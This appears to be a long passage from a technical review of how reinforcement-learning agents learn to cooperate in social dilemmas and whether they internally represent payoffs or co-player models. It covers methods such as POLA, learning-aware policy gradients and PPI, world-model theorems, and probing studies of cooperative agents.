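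Zhao and colleagues' alternative, POLA, measures each learning step by how much it changes behaviour. Each agent seeks a policy with a high return, with a penalty for moving far from its present policy, and assumes that its co-player does the same. This calculation depends only on what the policies do, so agents that behave alike also learn alike, provided the calculation has a single best answer. The exact calculation is usually too difficult, so the researchers used approximations. In repeated games where networks could use the whole history, LOLA agents often learned to always defect, whereas POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a co-player that always defected. POLA agents achieved similar results when they had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves.

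This finding suggests that a purely behavioural description of an agent may not predict how it will behave after more training. A defender of such descriptions could extend them to cover how the policy responds to training as well as to moves. This would preserve the functional account, but the two networks would then have different functional descriptions, so the defender would have to give up the claim that they are the same kind of agent. The extension would be unnecessary under exact POLA.

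None of this is a reason to think the networks represent payoffs. Agent 2 has no more information about the game when it stores φ instead of q. A change inside an agent can affect how it learns without changing what it represents.

### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA agents need their co-player's policy, its returns and an estimate of its learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed all three requirements by letting the agent see its co-player learn. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent plays 20 consecutive games of 10 rounds each and remembers all the moves. Its co-player, an independent learner, updates its policy after each game. The learning-aware agent tries to maximise its total reward over all 20 games, so it can discover by trial and error that its behaviour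 in one game affects how the co-player plays in the next.

One complication is that the independent learner plays 16 copies of each game in parallel and updates from all of them together. A single action by the learning-aware agent affects the rest of its own game, but through the update it also slightly affects the later games in all 16 copies. Meulemans and colleagues therefore weight each action by

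(1/16) × (remaining reward in this game) + (average reward in later games across the 16 copies),

and add up these contributions instead of averaging them. M-FOS, an earlier method, leaves out the 1/16 and so gives too much weight to the present game. When they trained the same network with M-FOS, the whole group defected.

Learning-aware agents that met only independent learners learned to extort them. An extortionate agent rewards its co-player for cooperating but keeps most of the gain. In the simplified game with p = 0 and s = 0.6, Agent 2 receives (2 × 0.6 − 1)q = 0.2q, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.2 a round. Agent 1 then earns 1.4. If Agent 1 played tit-for-tat instead (s = 1), each would earn 1.

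When two extortionate agents met, further training made them cooperate. Suppose both use s = 0.6. If one cooperates once more, it loses 1 point now but raises the chance that the other cooperates in the next round by 0.6, which adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points to its expected payoff. With little discounting, each agent therefore gains by reciprocating more often, so s rises for both. Agents adopt extortion because it makes others cooperate, and it also makes other extortionists cooperate.

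Meulemans and colleagues found that agents need both learning-aware co-players and co-players that aren't learning-aware to learn cooperation. When every agent in a group was learning-aware, agents that started out defecting kept defecting, because none could observe another agent learning and discover that reciprocity raises their payoffs. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, although they weren't told which kind of co-player they faced. The same reasoning explains a weakness in LOLA. If a LOLA agent looks many learning steps ahead, it treats its co-player as an independent learner, which the real co-player isn't, and it learns to extort. Two such agents get low payoffs because each is trying to extort the other.

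Learning-aware agents learn from their own rewards, but they also see the co-player's moves, so the method is not strictly payoff-based. They use the rewards of independent learners to learn that others respond to incentives, but they never receive a description of those incentives.

### Cooperation from guessing who the co-player is

Agents can also learn to cooperate without a separate group of independent learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in games of 100 rounds with the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed one-round-memory strategy whose five probabilities were each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents could remember the whole game but did not know what kind of co-player they had. Across ten runs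 with different random starting conditions, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other.

Either of two changes to the training replaced this cooperation with mutual defection. In one, the agents received the co-player's five probabilities at the start of each game, or a signal that the co-player was another learning agent. In the other, they played only against learning agents.

Weis and colleagues explain the results in three steps and tested each one separately:

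1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to work out from the first rounds what its co-player was doing and to switch to the best reply, all within one game and without changing its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent would adapt to whatever its co-player rewarded.
3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each one's behaviour pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced the change.

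The ability to adapt within a game therefore has the same role as the independent learners in Meulemans and colleagues' work. The random strategies make this ability useful, but adapting also leaves the agents open to extortion by each other. An agent that already knows what kind of opponent it faces has no need to adapt. It can also learn separate policies for fixed strategies and learning agents, in which case what it learns against fixed strategies doesn't improve its policy against learning agents.

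### Two ways to learn the same cooperation

Weis and colleagues obtained this result with two algorithms that treat rewards very differently. One was A2C, a standard actor–critic method. Its network maps past moves to an action and can play without the critic.

The other was a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement, or PPI. Its network receives moves and the agent's own rewards, and learns to predict what comes next, including its own next action and reward. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds with this network and adds up the rewards it predicts. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to

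p(a) × exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the network's own prediction of how likely the agent is to take action a, and Q(a) is the simulated return. The researchers then retrain the network on the games that result, so its predictions gradually come to include the improved choices.

A PPI agent's reward predictions carry information about the payoff of each outcome, and they influence its choices while it plays. If the agent predicted a reward of 1 instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, it would undervalue defection, and that error could explain one of its moves. By the standards set out earlier, this is good evidence that the agent represents its own payoffs.

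However, the predictions have only a small effect on any one decision. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01. If cooperating led to 15 rounds of mutual cooperation and defecting led to 15 rounds of mutual defection, the simulated returns would differ by 15 points. That difference would multiply the odds of cooperating by exp(0.15), or about 1.16, raising a 50% chance to 54%. Most of the trained agent's tendency to cooperate must come from p(a), which has built up over 30 rounds of retraining. If someone corrected the reward predictions after a change in payoffs but left p(a) unchanged, the agent would probably keep cooperating for some time.

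Neither algorithm gives an agent its co-player's rewards. The game is symmetric, so an agent that had learned its own four payoffs could work out the co-player's by swapping the roles, but neither method requires this. A PPI agent predicts the co-player's moves from patterns in past games and doesn't need to model what the co-player wants. A2C agents also learned to cooperate, so explicit reward prediction isn't necessary for this kind of cooperation either.

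A2C was less reliable than PPI. In the separate test of the third step, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation, then went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The A2C agent that learned to extort in the second step earned about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI agent, but its irregular play suggests it had found a peculiar weakness in its frozen co-player.

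We don't yet know what the A2C network contains. It must keep some record of how its co-player has behaved, and researchers may be able to decode the co-player's traits from its memory. But the payoffs were the same in every game, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network also represents them. The term "best response" describes only what an agent does. An agent could arrive at the best response by comparing expected payoffs, or by learning which action to take after which sequences of moves. A revaluation test could distinguish between these, but only with agents trained on several payoff tables.

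Payoff-maximising players who know that a game lasts 100 rounds defect from the start, by the backward reasoning described earlier. These agents could have learned the fixed length of their games from experience, but they still cooperated. They therefore weren't following that argument, though they may have been computing with payoffs over a shorter horizon.

### When knowing the co-player's identity hurts

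In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) also found that more information can reduce cooperation, though for a different reason. They trained 32 deep Q-learners that chose their own partners for the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learned from its own rewards and saw its co-player's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half the settings, it also saw a number identifying the co-player.

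When agents saw only one past action, adding the identity number reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions, significantly less than without it. When they saw 5 or 10 past actions, agents with the number cooperated with each other in more than half of their interactions, which was not a statistically significant difference from agents without it. Each setting had 20 runs, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

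Son and colleagues attribute the decline to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Agents tend to choose cooperators as partners, so a cooperator meets many different co-players, including some that exploit it. If it recognises each of them individually, it has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector. Few agents choose a defector, so it only has to learn how to exploit the partner it has picked. Without identity numbers, a cooperator can learn once to defect against anyone whose last action was a defection.

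In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, identifying the co-player removed the need to adapt within the game. Here, identifying the co-player stops agents from applying what they learned about one co-player to another. In both cases, the identity number contains no information about payoffs. These results therefore concern what an agent can generalise from and leave open whether knowing the co-player's payoffs would help or hurt.

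### Using one's own payoffs as a stand-in

An agent can also make up for missing information about its co-player's payoffs by assuming that they resemble its own. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built agents that do this. Each observes the situation, both players' actions and its own reward. From these it learns a value function Q(own action, co-player's action) and a model that predicts how the co-player will respond to each of its possible actions. It then scores an action a, with b for the co-player's action and b′ for the predicted response, as

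Q(a, b) + λQ(b′, a).

The second term is the agent's own value function with the roles swapped. It estimates how good the outcome is for the co-player, and λ sets the weight of this estimate.

In a single round with their payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and λ = 1, the agent scores 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting if it expects its co-player to cooperate. If it expects defection, it scores 0 + 4 = 4 for cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting. It cooperates in both cases, so a selfish co-player can exploit it. Against an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it earned about 0.7 a round while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

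To prevent this, Morri and colleagues gave the agent a second policy, trained with a minus sign in front of the swapped term. The agent keeps a running total of the value it has lost because the co-player cooperated less than the agent's own cooperative policy would have. In the single-round example, a defection against a cooperator adds R − S = 3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its second policy for a set number of rounds and then returns to cooperating. An agent with this rule and a PPO agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 a round, whereas two PPO agents earned 2. The rule worked even when both agents were still learning.

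| Method | Rewards used in learning | What the agent receives or models about its co-player | Payoff estimates used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Both players' | Its policy, or an estimate from its moves | None |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | Its own | Its moves over many games | None required |
| A2C with mixed co-players | Its own | Its moves in the present game | None required |
| PPI with mixed co-players | Its own | A prediction of its next moves | Predicted own rewards |
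| Reciprocal Q-augmentation with switching | Its own | A prediction of its responses, and a stand-in for its values | Learned values, to decide when to punish |

The table follows Morri and colleagues' description of what their agents need. They say their method requires no access to the co-player's policy, but their formula for training the tested version averages over that policy's action probabilities.

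The stand-in doesn't have to be accurate. In one test, the second player's payoffs were T = 9, R = 7, P = −2 and S = −4, while the first player's stayed at 4, 3, 1 and 0. The first player therefore valued its co-player's payoff from mutual cooperation at 3 instead of 7, but the pair still learned to cooperate. Morri and colleagues explain that the two players' payoffs only need to rank the outcomes in the same order.

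The error can matter if the order differs. Suppose the co-player actually receives 1 whenever the agent cooperates and 3 whenever it defects. An agent with the purely cooperative policy would still cooperate, because its swapped values don't match what the co-player actually receives. It would get 1 less than if it had defected, and its co-player would get 2 less. An agent that learned from the sum of both players' actual rewards would defect.

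## Must an agent that adapts to many games contain a model of the payoffs?

Weis and colleagues trained their networks on only one payoff table, so the networks could learn to cooperate without storing it. Doing well in many different situations is harder, and two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that the policy of a sufficiently adaptable agent contains a model of its environment. But both theorems take the agent's goals as given, so applying them to payoffs requires a further step.

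### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of variables that affect each other. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one of the variables, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without further practice. Its regret is the gap between the expected utility of its policy and that of the best possible policy.

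If the agent has no regret after any change of this kind, its choices determine a complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including which ones affect which and with what probabilities. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. The only exceptions are finely tuned combinations of probabilities and utilities.

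A stag hunt shows how a researcher could recover part of such a model. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. A hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average, so a best responder hunts stag only if q is above 0.75.

Suppose the co-player hunts stag 90% of the time and the researcher wants to find this figure from the agent's choices. The researcher leaves the co-player alone with probability w and otherwise makes it hunt hare, so the co-player hunts stag with probability 0.9w. Given the payoffs, the agent does better by hunting stag when this probability is above 0.75. The agent knows w, so it switches from hare to stag when w passes 5/6. The researcher, who also knows the payoffs, sees the switch and divides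 0.75 by 5/6 to get 0.9. If the weather influences the co-player, the researcher can measure its effect by fixing the weather and repeating the procedure, even if the agent never sees the weather.

The theorem has two conditions that matter for social dilemmas. First, the best choice must depend on the state of the environment. This rules out a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always best, so an agent that always defects has no regret and needs no model of its co-player. Second, the agent's choice must not influence the variables that its utility depends on. This rules out repeated games, because a move now affects what the co-player does later.

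Richens and Everitt expect that this second condition can be dropped. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation", so the condition may already be unnecessary.

### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of moving from one to another depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities never change. The agent sees the state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

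The agent also receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − f) times the best possible chance, where f is the agent's failure rate.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma fits this description if the co-player uses a suitable strategy that depends only on the last round. The states are the four possible outcomes of that round, and the only unknown probabilities are the co-player's chances of cooperating after each of them. A world model of this game is therefore a model of the co-player's strategy. The theorem doesn't cover grim trigger, because nothing the agent does can restore mutual cooperation after a defection. It also doesn't cover a co-player that is still learning,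 because its chances of cooperating after each outcome change over time.

The researcher recovers one of the probabilities by giving the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Suppose the co-player defects 30% of the time after mutual cooperation. The agent has to cooperate after mutual cooperation ten times and bet on how many of those times the co-player will defect. It starts with cooperation to bet on "at most r times" and with defection to bet on "more than r times".

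With r = 2, the chance of at most two defections is 38%, so an optimal agent starts by defecting. With r = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it starts by cooperating. A switch at r = 3 tells the researcher that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, and longer goals narrow the range. For a true probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−f))).

With P = 0.3, the error bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent at goal depth 43. An agent that succeeds half as often has the same bound at depth 85, so an accurate model can be recovered even from an unreliable agent if its goals are long enough.

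Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. An agent whose goals all concern only the next state just needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal. It behaves the same whether its two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind puts no limits on any transition probability. The stag hunter also looks only one step ahead, but its choices reveal a probability because the researcher changes the environment and not just the goal.

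### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For the result to cover agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet the researcher learns nothing about the environment from its choices. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the odds are uneven enough, so the researcher can still find roughly where its preference changes.

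In the extension to partial observation, a sufficiently successful policy determines the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can complete the test goals by placing the right bet with its first action and then moving at random. There is no time limit, so the agent eventually makes the required number of attempts, and it may achieve a goal without detecting that it has.

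The agent still has to know the odds to place the right bet, but it doesn't have to navigate or keep track of where it is. If the goals were about the agent's observations and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

### The good regulator theorem

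Both DeepMind papers reject the common reading of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", as proof that successful control requires a model. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model, in which the action for each state stands for that state.

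But a deterministic policy can give the same action in every state. On this reading, always-defect would be a model of any game where it was the best policy, although it contains no information that distinguishes the states. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they require the agent's choices to change with the environment or the goal, and they specify how to calculate the probabilities from those changes.

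### From the environment to the payoffs

The environments in the 2025 theorem have no rewards. For example, an agent given the goal "return to mutual cooperation" must predict how its co-player will respond, but it doesn't need to know what mutual cooperation is worth. The same policy would meet the theorem's conditions whether that payoff, R, was 3 or 300.

Richens and colleagues infer the environment from the policy and the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy and the environment. Someone who knows only the policy may be unable to tell which combination of environment and goal produced it. For example, the agent in the stag hunt would also switch at w = 5/6 if the payoff for hare were 2 and the co-player hunted stag 60% of the time.

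The theorem could apply to payoffs if they were part of the state. If an agent saw how many points it received each round and could reliably pursue goals such as "receive 5 points, then 3", its policy would have to reflect which outcomes bring which payoffs. But the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only maximises its total reward, because that agent has one goal.

A researcher who wants to infer payoffs from a best responder can instead control the co-player's probability of hunting stag and watch when the agent switches. Let A be the agent's gain from choosing stag over hare when the co-player hunts stag, and B its loss from doing so when the co-player hunts hare. Stag is better when qA is greater than (1−q)B, so the switching point is

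q = B/(A + B).

When the payoff for hare is 3, A is 1 and B is 3, so the agent switches at 0.75. When the payoff for hare is 2, A and B are both 2, so the agent switches at 0.5. The switching point therefore determines the ratio of A to B, both of which are differences between payoffs.

The switching point doesn't reveal the scale of the payoffs, since 40, 0 and 30 give the same point as 4, 0 and 3. It also doesn't reveal how much the agent benefits from the co-player's choice. If the agent received 5 extra points whenever the co-player hunted stag, whatever the agent did, it would still switch at 0.75.

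This second gap matters more for social dilemmas. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, lowering both T and R by 3 gives T = 2, R = 0, P = 1 and S = 0. Defection is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, but mutual cooperation is now worse than mutual defection. In a single round, a best responder defects in both games, so we can't tell from its choices whether it is in a dilemma.

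We can infer more from repeated games, because the agent has to weigh mutual cooperation against mutual defection. If a best responder starts cooperating against grim trigger at δ = 0.5, then (T−R)/(T−P) = 0.5, so T − R equals R − P. If it starts cooperating at δ = 0.6 when the co-player is equally likely to always defect or play grim trigger, then 1 − (R−P)/(T−S) = 0.6, so R − P is 40% of T − S. Setting S to 0 and T to 5 gives R = 3 and P = 1. Two switching points therefore determine all four of the agent's own payoffs, apart from their unit and zero point.

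Neither experiment shows whether an agent must model the co-player's payoffs. The agent already has the probability that the co-player will hunt stag or the set of strategies the co-player might be playing, so it can ignore those payoffs.

An agent that always plays the same stag hunt could store only the switching point, 0.75, about the payoffs, but this wouldn't work for an agent that plays many different hunts. Suppose an agent is given the payoffs first and is told only later that its partner will hunt stag with probability q = 0.6. It should hunt hare if hare pays 3 and stag if hare pays 2. Its internal state must already differ between the two cases when it receives q, because otherwise it would act the same in both. The same argument applies to any two stag hunts with different switching points if we choose a q between those points.

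An agent that plays all the games well must therefore retain enough information to determine each game's switching point. But it doesn't have to retain the payoffs, because it could calculate the switching point of 0.75 as soon as it sees 4, 0 and 3, then discard those numbers.

### What "reasonably reasoning" agents must know

The DeepMind theorems show that if an agent succeeds, its policy contains a model. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues in the other direction, from what agents know to how they will play. The agents are a mathematical description of language models that reason about their co-players. Each has a finite list of strategies its co-player might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one strategy according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang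 proves that, under certain conditions, such agents eventually play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The main theorem assumes that all the players' payoffs are common knowledge. Each agent's list of possible co-player strategies must also include the true one, and the agent must eventually rule out any strategy that would give its own plans different values than the true one does.

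Kang then drops the assumption that agents know the payoffs. Each agent sees only its own payoffs, which vary randomly around unknown averages. It has a second list, of payoff tables that might be its own, which must include the true one. The agent never has to learn its co-player's payoffs, because it can already predict the co-player's moves from the strategies on the first list.

The agent doesn't need to identify its own table exactly either. Two tables count as equivalent if each plan open to the agent has the same value under both, against every strategy on its list. For example, suppose the list contains only grim trigger and always-defect, and the agent has already defected. The co-player will then defect forever, so tables that differ only in T and R are equivalent.

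Kang's result therefore can't show that successful agents must represent payoffs, because it assumes that agents know or can learn their own payoffs. It doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Kang also analyses agents that predict only the co-player's next move and respond to it. These agents settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. So an agent can use its payoffs correctly in every round and still fail to cooperate.

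Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open language model. The model outputs a guess at its co-player's strategy, and a later step simulates several possible replies and picks the one with the highest value. The system as a whole therefore uses payoffs, but its success wouldn't show that the language model compares them internally.

### Is a recoverable model a representation?

Even if a researcher can reconstruct a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not represent what the model describes. The model might only be another way of describing the agent's behaviour.

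One reason to call the recovered model a representation is that it has to match the real environment. Savage's theorem, by contrast, can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that has learned nothing, and Richens and colleagues point out that it might do so even for one that acts at random. Their procedure recovers the true probabilities, and the guarantee depends on the agent's success. They also argue that a network's activations must encode the model, because the network computes its policy from them.

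The number of possible goals strengthens this case. Cifuentes notes that it grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no realistic agent could store a separate answer for each one. An agent that handled them all would almost certainly have to work out its answers from some shared information.

However, the proof needs only a small set of goals, and an agent could store the answers for those goals. In the example with ten occasions, an agent that stored only the rule "start by cooperating if r is 3 or more" would place every bet correctly. The researcher calculates a probability of about 0.3 from that 3, but the agent never performs this calculation.

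The researcher also can't tell from the recovered model why the agent makes mistakes. If the agent switched at r = 5, the researcher would infer a probability of about 0.5. The agent might have the wrong probability, or it might have the right one and miscalculate the odds. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly. They also say the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it or what the agent knows.

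The second view is right about what the theorems prove. They show that the agent carries the information, which is one of the three requirements for a representation described earlier. They don't show the other two, that a particular internal state guides the agent's choices and that an error in this state would explain a mistake. The argument from the number of goals makes such a state likely in a very general agent, but it assumes that the agent's storage is limited and isn't part of the proof.

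Researchers could look for that state by changing activations. Richens and colleagues warn that this approach risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. The reasoning would be circular if researchers assumed that the agent responds sensibly, but they can test whether it does and may find that it doesn't. For example, if an agent that plays many stag hunts stores the payoff for hare in one place, changing the stored value from 3 to 2 should move the agent's switching point from 0.75 to 0.5 and change how much it would give up for a guaranteed hare.

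## What have probes found inside networks trained to cooperate?

Most researchers who have probed networks that learned to cooperate through reinforcement learning have looked for information about the partner, in games where the players want the same outcome. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents had to spread out over several spots in a two-dimensional world. A linear decoder could predict from one agent's hidden layer where the others were heading. The agents had also developed preferences for particular spots during training, which made it harder for them to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. An agent that usually heads for the same spot is easy to predict, so the decoder may partly have picked up these habits.

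### A kitchen with fast and slow partners

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two players make soup and share a reward for each soup they deliver. The two jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The learning agent is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers, which it updates at every time step and can use as memory.

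The agent's partner doesn't learn, and works at a different speed in each job. One partner might wait one step between actions when filling the pot and nine when serving. The researchers drew new speeds for every episode and didn't show them to the agent, but they let the agent tell its partner which job to do. The agent therefore benefits from finding out which job its partner does faster. Training rewarded the agent only for soup and, early on, for steps towards making it, such as putting onions in the pot, and never required it to predict anything about its partner.

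In tests with new partners, this agent earned more than a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster. Some of this behaviour could come from a simple rule, such as leaving the partner in its current job while soup keeps coming and otherwise switching its job.

To see what the agent remembered, the researchers recorded its hidden states with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner, most of all for the agent trained with many partners. The probes were least accurate on another recurrent network, which had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. They did better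 even on the network trained with only one partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can influence what those partners do. As further support, they found that when they made the learning agent itself faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

But some of the difference in accuracy could come from the agents' choices rather than from a separate record of the partner's speed. An agent that tells a fast server to serve will have traces of that decision in its hidden state, and a probe can use them to guess the partner's speed. The agent without influence makes no such decision. Putting every agent through the same fixed schedule of jobs while recording its hidden states would remove this source of difference.

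Training with one partner gave the network no reason to tell partners apart, so its result also needs explaining. A slow partner changes what the agent sees, and a recurrent network will keep some trace of that even if the trace doesn't help it play. Probing an untrained network playing with the same partners would show how much information survives in this way, which the random numbers can't show because they contain no trace of the partner. The probes were also trained and tested on the same 46 partners, in different episodes, so they could have learned to recognise individual partners instead of measuring speed in a way that applies to new ones.

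### Changing the partner and blinding the agent

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the agent's partner halfway through each test episode, replacing one that was faster at filling the pot with one that was faster at serving. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved its new partner to serving. Its hidden states also shifted towards those recorded with partners that were faster at serving. The agent therefore updates its memory during play without changing its weights.

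In the third experiment, the agent could observe only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partners worked only on the ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, the agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. The network trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and the network without memory delivered 1.08.

Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that the blind agent also models its partner, but they infer this from the agent's success rather than from its hidden states. The agent might compensate for a bad partner without keeping any record of how bad it is, by following a rule such as "if the soup isn't ready when I come to collect it, fetch the onions myself".

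None of the three experiments changed a hidden state to see whether the agent's decision changed. For future work, the researchers suggest a related test: starting an agent with its memory from the end of an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving it memory from an episode with a different partner would be a stronger test. If memory from an episode with a slow server led the agent to assign a fast server to the pot, the wrong information would explain the mistake.

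### Why a partner's speed is not a payoff

Even a successful transplant would not settle whether the agents represent the game's payoffs, because the players share one reward and neither can gain by defecting at the other's expense.

A partner's speed is more like a co-player's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma than like a payoff. It helps the agent predict how much soup each assignment will produce. That could be counted as information about payoffs, but the agent can know it without knowing what soup is worth. If every soup brought 100 points instead of 1, the best assignments would be the same.

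Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, came closer to measuring value. They trained pairs of recurrent agents to reach two targets within two time steps of each other, a task modelled on one they gave to mice. They compared these with agents that earned rewards individually. In the coordinating agents, the partner's position accounted for more of the network's activity. The critic's estimate of future reward also rose when the partner reached its target, but only if the agent was within a step or two of its own. In the individually rewarded agents, the estimate stayed flat.

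This shows that the networks had learned when a reward was likely, but not that they represented its size, because every successful attempt brought the same 4 points. A signal that tracked only whether both agents were in position would have risen at the same moments. The estimate is also the critic's output, which the agent doesn't need when it chooses an action, although the critic and the policy share recurrent units.

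Jiang and colleagues also disrupted units that were active when agents decided to wait or to go ahead, and the agents then cooperated less. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) disrupted patterns of activity shared by two interacting agents, which substantially reduced their social actions. Both results show that the disrupted activity matters for the behaviour, but not what information it carries, since damage to almost any part of a decision process can make the decisions worse.

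Making information easier for probes to read doesn't always improve cooperation either. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) describes a change to training that made probes of partner behaviour more accurate in Overcooked. When the agents had their full history of play, their returns with familiar partners rose in all three training runs. With unfamiliar partners, returns rose by 9.3 and 0.7 in two runs and fell by 13.3 in the third.

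### Stronger evidence from a puzzle game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines probes with a more specific intervention. Its Sokoban agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. The researchers guessed that the agent would plan using the direction from which it will next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Linear probes predicted both much more accurately from the network than from the board itself.

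The researchers then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan that the probes decoded became a better predictor of what the agent later did, as one would expect if the network was still computing the plan.

Finally, they edited the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for the short route, and its direction for moving along the long route to the activations at the start of that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates for edits to the first and last of the network's three layers, alongside those for random directions of similar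 size.

| Edit | Layer | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | First | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent takes the long path | Last | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | First | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | Last | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the agent's path, so their averages are rough. The edits to the last layer are still good evidence that the agent uses these plans. They also meet the requirement that an error in the representation should explain a mistake in behavior, because the agent took a worse route when its internal plan was wrong.

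This method worked because every level needs a different plan. But the rewards followed the same rules in every level, so the method couldn't have shown whether the agent represents what a box on a target is worth.

### An experiment on payoffs

Nobody appears to have done the same for payoffs in a social dilemma. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that reads payoffs from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The searches covered payoff probes in social dilemmas, hidden states of agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and interpretability in sequential social dilemmas. Such a study could exist elsewhere or use other terms. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call work on interpreting such agents "anecdotal" and recommend probes and steering, among other methods. Research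 on language models has gone further with dilemmas. For instance, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reads a model's belief about its opponent's strategy.

An experiment on payoffs would have to vary them between games without telling the agent what they are. Suppose a recurrent network plays against grim trigger, with R fixed at 3 and S at 0. Before each game, the experimenter draws T between 3.5 and 5.5 and P between 0.5 and 2.5. The network sees only the moves and its own rewards. Each game begins with eight practice rounds in which the experimenter dictates both players' moves, so that each of the four outcomes occurs twice. The experimenter then resets the co-player, tells the network δ, and starts the real game.

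From the two sums for grim trigger, the agent should defect if P is above

P* = (R − (1−δ)T)/δ.

| δ | P* when T = 5 | P* when T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
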